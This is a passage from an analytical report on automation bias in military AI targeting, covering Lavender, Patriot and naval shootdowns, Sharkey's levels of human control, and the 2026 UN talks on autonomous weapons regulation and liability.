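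The seven stages are the military's best answer to the charge of rubber-stamping, because an officer in the first stage might not know about a careful check in the fifth. The strength of that answer depends on whether a later stage checked the man's identity again, using separate evidence. If the later stages dealt only with the choice of bomb and the number of civilians nearby, they would not have caught a mistaken identification.

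### If the approval was policy

Keating (2026) offers a psychological explanation in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, arguing that human over-reliance on AI may already have killed civilians in Gaza. The opposing view is that officers approved names quickly because their superiors wanted them to. If commanders set the threshold and told officers to accept every name that passed it, an unbiased officer would have approved the same people.

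Much of the testimony supports this objection. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors "really shouted at us" to bring more. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army accepted the margin of error. Pressure may also have come from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Ben Daniel's essay is openly polemical, but the demand it describes is consistent with B.'s account.

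The officers also seem to have known how often Lavender was wrong. An officer who approves a name while believing it has a 10% chance of being wrong may have judged the machine's accuracy correctly, and so would not be showing automation bias. The fault then lies in accepting a 10% chance of bombing the wrong man's home, which more training on the limits of AI would not change.

Workload doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day. Fifty checks would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, or two and a half hours at three minutes each. He had other duties, but it seems he could have spent somewhat longer on each check, so keeping them short was probably a choice, though not necessarily his.

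The policy on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the errors on the list. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category. Suppose, much more conservatively, that ten strikes each kill the listed man and five civilian bystanders, and that one of the ten listed men is a civilian. The strikes kill 51 civilians. A perfect reviewer would stop the one mistaken strike and save six civilians, or about 12%, but the other 45 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

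The objection is also consistent with the experiment in which Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes based on AI intelligence than on human analysis. Nobody had ordered the participants to accept the AI's output, so if officers in Gaza routinely accepted AI output, the reason may not have been a general deference to machines. But the participants were answering a survey and had no superiors demanding more targets.

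### How procedure and bias could reinforce each other

Trust in the machine contributed to the policy. B. said that officers made checks at first, but stopped after finding that Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time. This resembles the laboratory finding that people stop monitoring a machine with a steady record. Once the army had dropped the checks, officers had fewer chances to find mistakes, and the lack of reported mistakes could have seemed to justify the decision. The army probably also kept relying on the 90% figure after the conditions of the sample no longer held.

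The people who write a procedure can be biased too. Two people told the Post that former commanders had met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200, and three said the unit had removed several leaders considered resistant to the technology. An audit had found one language program less accurate than a human officer. If the unit's leaders discounted such warnings, the bias was built into the policy, as the US Army's trust in Patriot was built into its training.

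Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance mainly to human error, except where standard procedures require operators to follow the software without critical thought. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and state coercion, describes an intermediate case, in which Lavender's automation gives operators the option of deferring and so leaves less opportunity to contest its output. An officer who always defers without being ordered to may be showing a bias that the procedure permits.

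B. also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His worry about grieving soldiers is reasonable, but his remark that the machine made it easier is close to describing the moral buffer that the ICRC warns about. Officers who felt that way would find it easier to carry out a policy of quick approval.

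Still, if every order to trust the software counts as bias in whoever gave it, no evidence could favour the policy explanation. Bias is also a poor explanation for lowering the threshold on slow days, because doing so adds people with lower scores. The existing testimony makes policy the better explanation of why officers approved names so routinely, though bias more plausibly explains why they and their commanders remained comfortable with the results.

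### Reading surveillance of a listed man

Assimilation bias could have had little effect on a 20-second check of someone's voice, because the officer was hardly interpreting anything. It matters more in the longer reviews, where an analyst looked at calls, movements and photographs of a man the software had already marked as a probable fighter.

An analyst who believes a man is a fighter may see his frequent changes of phone and address as an attempt to avoid surveillance. But one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, and families under bombardment also move. These changes may already have raised the man's score, so an analyst who treats them as confirmation counts them twice, as the Patriot crew did with the missing IFF reply.

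Lavender's score is legitimate evidence. If 90% of listed men are militants, an analyst should start from odds of 9 to 1. A change of address that is equally common among militants and civilians should not change those odds. If the analyst wrongly thinks it is twice as common among militants, the odds become 18 to 1, and the apparent chance of a mistake falls from 10% to about 5%. A few more such misreadings would make almost anyone on the list seem certain to be a militant.

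Conversations are even harder to interpret. According to the Post, Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and software could not tell when people were talking about fruit. A human who knows the context should do better, but a label identifying the speaker as a militant could lead an analyst to hear an ordinary remark about fruit as code. No published testimony describes an analyst making this mistake about a man on Lavender's list, so assimilation bias is a plausible risk here rather than a finding.

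Commanders had even less information. A former senior official told the Post that reports to them did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by human sources. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a finding can't be deferring to software, but can still mistake two reports based on the same phone data for independent ones and interpret later information in light of them.

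### What records could settle

Testimony can't separate policy from bias very well, because officers may not know why they stopped checking, and some have reasons to blame their orders. Military records would be more useful:

| Record | Would favour policy | Would favour bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written orders | Analysts had to accept names above a threshold | Analysts had to verify every name, and did not |
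| Logs of the files they opened | Rules or access limits kept them from the underlying intelligence | They opened files with contrary evidence and approved the names anyway |
| Review times | Reviews were short only where the rules allowed it | Reviews stayed short despite a duty to verify and enough time |
| Rejection rates | Analysts caught more wrong names once stricter rules returned | They kept approving wrong names under stricter rules |

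Logs of these checks may exist, because the Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, and computers often record such actions. An analyst who never clicked, even though the rules required it and there was time, would have shown the weak form of automation bias. An analyst who clicked, saw that the phone now belonged to the militant's brother, and still approved the strike would have shown the strong form, unless an order left no choice.

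Investigators could interpret rejection rates only if they established independently who was a militant, which is difficult after a strike has destroyed the house. They could instead give analysts old files on people whose status is known and show Lavender's score on only half of them. If analysts with full authority to reject a name still missed more errors when they could see a high score, orders could not explain the difference.

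## Proposed and adopted rules for human control

Most proposed rules for autonomous weapons require a human to keep some control but differ widely on what that human must do. Noel Sharkey's primer for diplomats is one of the most specific, with a scale of five levels of control. Governments have been vaguer. The United States has a policy for its own weapons, dozens of states have endorsed a non-binding declaration, and a UN group has agreed on elements of a possible treaty, which states will keep drafting until the end of 2028.

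### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machines:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable under conditions |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
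| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

The scale rules out both of the usual safeguards, a human in the loop (level 3) and a human on the loop (level 4).

Level 1 requires the commander to know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, notice anything that has changed since the planning, think actively about the attack, have time to weigh its necessity and likely side effects, and be able to stop it quickly. Sharkey treats these five conditions as necessary for meaningful human control of any weapon. They are strict enough that an artillery crew firing at coordinates from an hour-old report would probably fail them, even with no software involved.

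The objection to level 3 is automation bias. The timed veto at level 4 makes the bias worse, because the operator has even less time for doubt. It also reverses a legal default. Under the law of war, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. With a timed veto, the attack goes ahead if the operator is still in doubt when the time runs out. This is the better of the two arguments against level 4, because it applies even to an operator with no bias.

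Choosing from a list (level 2) at least requires the operator to compare targets. Sharkey would accept it if the operator has enough time and no distractions, and deliberates about whether each attack is necessary and whether any of the suggested targets is lawful. A ranked list worries him more, because a hurried operator may just take the top target.

### Where real weapons fall on the scale

Patriot is at level 3 in semi-automatic mode and level 4 in automatic mode, so its crew can move it between these levels with a switch. A rule about levels therefore has to cover how soldiers use a weapon as well as how engineers design it. Landmines are at level 5, and so are weapons that search an area for a radar signal and attack its source.

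The two naval shootdowns fit the scale badly. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people decided that the aircraft were hostile and chose to fire, which is formally level 1. The crews met few of level 1's conditions, so Sharkey could fairly reply that this was not level 1 control. But if so, the safety of an attack depends mainly on those conditions, and we can infer little about it from who selected the target.

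Lavender appears to fit level 2, because it produced a list from which officers could choose. But some officers said they approved each name after checking only that the target was a man. If so, they were working at level 3 at best.

Some Ukrainian drones are harder to place on a scale based on who selects the target, because the scale leaves out the seconds after the pilot's decision. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone then flies the last few hundred metres by itself, even if jamming has cut the radio link. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* describes the use of AI in that war as partial, aimed at solving particular operational problems rather than at full autonomy. A human has selected the target, as at level 1. But once the link is gone, the pilot can't call off the attack if a soldier surrenders or a civilian car pulls up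 beside the target. And if the tracking software loses the marked vehicle and locks on to another one, the drone attacks something that no human chose, which is level 5 in effect.

### Is approving a machine's choice always unsafe?

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 is weaker than it looks. He relies on the Tomahawk experiment, but its participants picked a missile from a table with the best candidates marked, which is closer to a ranked list (level 2) than to approving a single target. He also cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example of what a fast veto does. But the crew that shot down the Tornado probably had to approve the launch, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of an order that was not meant as an order to fire.

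Other experiments support him better. In the targeting study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, fairly reliable software that recommended a decision impaired decisions more when it was wrong than software that only organised the information. Hurry can't be the whole problem, because even the most experienced radiologists reading mammograms, who were not under attack, classified fewer than half of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

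However, the West Point cadets rarely changed a right answer because of bad advice, and Skitka's students showed no general preference for the computer when they could see both its report and the gauges. Both groups had something to check the machine against, and the cadets had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A review of 40 studies likewise found that people with a single task showed automation bias mainly when the machine's answer was hard to verify.

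The evidence is therefore against approval by someone who can't check the target or has no reason to. Much of level 3 works this way in practice, and so does some of level 2. If each of five targets on a list has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the officer has no evidence that separates them, the officer may well feel more in control by choosing one, but that target still has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as if the software had proposed it alone.

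In a better version of level 3, the operator examines the sensor data and records a judgment before seeing what the software selected. If the two differ, someone else examines the target using a separate source. This would probably satisfy most of the conditions for level 1, but it loses much of the speed that made the software attractive, and an air-defence crew with a minute to decide could not do it.

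There is still a case for banning level 3 outright. An inspector can find out whether a weapon waits for approval, and perhaps whether operators see one target or several, but can't easily check whether an operator deliberated. A crude rule that armies follow may protect more people than a precise one that they can claim to follow without doing so. This argument would be stronger if level 2 were reliably safer than level 3.

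### What three official texts require

None of the main official texts adopts anything like the five levels:

| | US Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | UN group's draft, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous US weapons | Military AI generally, including decision support | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Use within a responsible human chain of command | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
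| Automation bias | Indirectly, through interfaces, testing and training | Train personnel to reduce the risk | States should "prevent and mitigate" it "as much as possible" |
| Assimilation bias | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Status, December 2026 | Internal US policy | Voluntary commitment | Superseded by the group's September 2026 report, which is not binding either |

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise beforehand by deciding where and against what to use a weapon. It does not require a human to approve every US attack, though people often read it that way. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the Directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption covers much of what Patriot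 and Aegis crews do.

The Directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give them clear feedback on the system's status. This requirement was in force when the Gettysburg's IFF failed in 2024 without its operators knowing, so a sound written requirement was evidently not enough to keep operators informed.

The current version dates from 25 January 2023, and Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) still cites it. Because it is department policy, not a statute, the department can rewrite it. This is one reason *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill.

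Department policy can also affect what a contract prohibits. OpenAI's agreement with the US military reportedly bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). If the policy requires only appropriate judgment, that clause may prohibit less than it seems to.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, is the broadest of these rules but also the weakest. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for personnel who use or approve military AI to learn enough about a system's limits to make their own judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to AI systems that generate target lists as well as to autonomous weapons.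 It is not legally binding and has no enforcement mechanism.

Under the more detailed draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, states should limit the types of target that a weapon can engage by itself, and the area, duration and number of its engagements. They should also make sure that it can't significantly change its mission without human involvement and that someone can deactivate it in time. The draft would therefore allow a weapon at level 5 if people had restricted it well enough in advance and it complied with the law of war.

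The clause on automation bias is in a list of things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, Stop Killer Robots asked for that phrase to be deleted so that the list could become a set of obligations. The words "as much as possible" weaken the clause further, because an army could hold a half-hour briefing and claim it had done everything possible, and that claim would be hard to contradict.

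The draft's closest reference to assimilation bias is a clause on "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", which seems to be about software. Under another clause, states should provide personnel with policies, doctrine and procedures that are consistent with the law of war. This clause may be more useful because doctrine can create the expectation of an attack, as the regional command's orders did aboard the Vincennes. A rule aimed at assimilation bias could require commanders to state in advance what evidence would show that a target is harmless, since a crew has no way to find out that it is wrong if its commanders can't think of any.

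### The talks of 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording left open whether the result would be a treaty.

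Varella reports that at the March session the US refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. The wording matters for automation bias because an operator who trusts a machine too much is normally acting in good faith. The operator's decision would therefore satisfy a standard based on good faith, whereas a standard based on control at least raises the question of whether the operator could have decided otherwise. During the same week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70.

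The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. It defines autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where an earlier draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because in a network of sensors and software, different parts may identify, check and attack a target on different days. Read literally, the new definition could cover components merely because they can contribute.

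This could matter for targeting software. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) says the legal concern with decision-support systems is over-reliance, whereas with autonomous weapons it is whether users can foresee and control the effects. If a program that lists targets feeds a weapon that can also fire without approval, the program might count as part of an autonomous weapon even while officers approve every strike. Probably few governments meant to agree to that.

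The report also left out provisions that campaigners wanted. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft that went into the final session no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon still searching for the bus would not detect the change. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

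Support looked broad before the November review conference. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states as supporters of binding rules, including some that were only open to negotiating them.

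The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law already covers these weapons. States instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only at the end whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. As of December 2026, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons exists, and the UN clause on automation bias has never been legally binding.

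### Who answers for a wrong approval

Existing law applies in the meantime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The US and Israel have not joined it, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state. An operator who approves a target without making a feasible check has probably breached this duty, regardless of the software's output. The GGE on LAWS draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

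The word "feasible" leaves room for an excuse, since an operator with 20 seconds can't do much. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking can't use the lack of time to excuse a failure to check. If so, whoever set the pace is mainly responsible for the breach.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does so intentionally, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates that intent. An operator who attacked a civilian because they sincerely believed the machine's mistaken label did not intend to attack a civilian. Awkwardly, this means that greater trust in the machine strengthens the operator's defence.

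The difference between weak and strong automation bias can affect criminal liability. An operator who never opened the file was careless, which is usually not enough for a conviction. One who opened it, saw that the phone now belonged to the target's brother and approved the strike anyway knew about the risk, which some courts would call recklessness. In the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read its statute as requiring more.

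Suppose an officer approves 50 names and knows that each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The officer is therefore almost certain that at least one approval will be wrong, but doesn't know which one, and for each name the most reasonable belief is still that the target is a militant. Under criminal law, each attack is usually assessed separately, and it is unsettled whether near-certainty that the list contains an error amounts to intent towards the person wrongly on it.

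Prosecutors might charge the commander instead. A commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander should have known about them and failed to act. But this requires a crime by the subordinate, and if the operator's honest mistake means there was no crime, the commander may not be liable for it either. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander was personally responsible, for example for ordering attacks on names that nobody had verified. States remain responsible for violations either way and may owe compensation, but state responsibility does not carry prison sentences.

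Tougher personal liability might not make operators much more careful, either. In the experiments, having to justify their performance helped students but had no significant effect on professional pilots.

### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware of bias?

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in binding law, but it doesn't apply to weapons because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk civilian systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to supply them in a way that enables the human overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output.

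Legal scholars have questioned whether requiring awareness of automation bias can work. Awareness is a state of mind, which a regulator can't observe directly, and it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Telling Skitka's students to verify every direction made no difference, and teaching them how automation misleads people only partly helped. The duty also falls first on the system's manufacturer, but the customer decides how many cases an employee must handle per hour and what happens to employees who reject too many.

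Even if authorities cannot directly enforce awareness of automation bias, they can inspect the instructions, training and interface meant to support it. For example, they can check whether rejecting an output takes more clicks than accepting it. Technical standards could make these checks more specific. It would then be fairly easy to catch a company that did nothing about the bias, but not one that did only the minimum.

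A test of results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. An inspector could slip known errors into an overseer's ordinary work and count how many the overseer catches and how many correct outputs the overseer wrongly rejects. The test doesn't need many planted errors. If overseers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish real checking from rubber-stamping. An army could run the same test in exercises, and the UN drafters could replace "as much as possible" with a duty to run it and keep the results. Crews might behave better in an exercise than at war, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

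### The case for banning what nobody can supervise

Campaigners for prohibition can argue that some tasks give supervisors too little information to judge the weapon's decisions. Better training would have made the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more doubtful, but it would have given them hardly any more evidence. If a weapon's normal use puts people in that position, calling them supervisors is misleading and blames them for errors they could not have caught.

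Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, because the draft tells states to maintain control but does not make clear that weapons that make such control impossible are themselves illegal.

The argument is strongest for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected by law but may look much like one who is still fighting, whereas a tank can't surrender in a comparable way. The ICRC also warns that police forces might use such weapons, and that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published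 on its blog after the review conference, says a specific ban on anti-personnel systems is urgently needed.

A general ban on autonomous weapons is hardest to justify for ballistic missile defence, because a ship or base may be lost if its weapons wait for a person to deliberate, and an incoming missile has no civilians on board. Banning autonomous attacks on people while permitting them against missiles avoids most of this problem, but the software must still distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft such as the Tornado. A ban would also not cover Lavender, because it never released a weapon.

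### The case for training, testing and design standards

Those who would permit autonomous weapons that meet standards can point out that the shootdowns had identifiable causes in the displays, classification criteria and IFF equipment, and that engineers can fix these without giving up the weapon. A ban would also prevent attacks that the machine gets right, including interceptions that save lives.

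Standards don't have to rely on vigilant operators. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over a weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which it operates, and control through the interface while the weapon is running. Automation bias mainly threatens the last. If engineers restrict a weapon to attacking radars, or commanders switch it on only over open sea for ten minutes, the limit holds even if the operator isn't paying attention. This seems to be the best argument for standards, and it is a reason to prefer the UN draft's limits on area, duration and targets to its clause on automation bias.

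Standards may also be the most that the major military powers will accept, as the review conference suggested. A ban without the US and Russia might still influence them, but it would not bind their forces, which have some of the most advanced weapons.

The main reason to doubt these rules is the record of implementation. The US Army had Hawley's recommendations on Patriot crews in 2004, but training courses were not much longer by 2017. ARI adds that autonomy is most useful where communications fail and decisions must be fast, but in those conditions AI models are also most fragile, automation bias is strongest and no human is available to step in. Standards can only reduce the bias. According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*, the software engineer Laura Nolan told a House of Lords inquiry that eliminating it completely was unrealistic.

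### Güneysu's case against relying on supervision

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Automation Bias*, Güneysu (2024) argues that human supervision "will yield negative results" because people are too willing to follow an autonomous system's solutions. A supervisor who accepts every solution exercises no real control and makes it easier for those responsible for war crimes to escape punishment. Güneysu therefore disputes an assumption that supporters of bans and standards often share, that human control is the second-best option for states that can't get a ban or don't want one, and leans towards a ban or comprehensive restraint.

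Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors is still slightly better than none if everything else stays the same, but having a human approver may reassure commanders enough to put more targets through the system. In the invented example used earlier, 1,000 proposed targets include 50 wrong ones, and such a reviewer lets 45 through. If commanders put about 11% more targets through, the number of wrong targets approved returns to 50. With a 20% increase it reaches 54, which is worse than having no reviewer and the original number of targets. Nobody has measured how much a human approver changes what commanders are willing to do, so this effect is only a possibility, though the officers' accounts of Lavender make it easy to believe.

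Güneysu also expects automation bias to cancel "most if not all" of the benefit of supervision. The experiments don't support that as a general rule, because people with independent evidence and some knowledge of the task often resisted bad advice, and the cadets did so most of the time. The prediction fits better when the operator has neither the evidence nor the knowledge.

Even if human supervisors were useless everywhere, a ban would not automatically follow. One could instead propose removing them and relying on testing, as the Navy does when it tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. To justify a ban, Güneysu needs a further premise, either that the weapons make too many mistakes by themselves or that killing without human judgment is wrong even when the machine is accurate. Engineers could in principle test whether the weapons make too many mistakes,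 but experiments on automation bias cannot settle the moral question.
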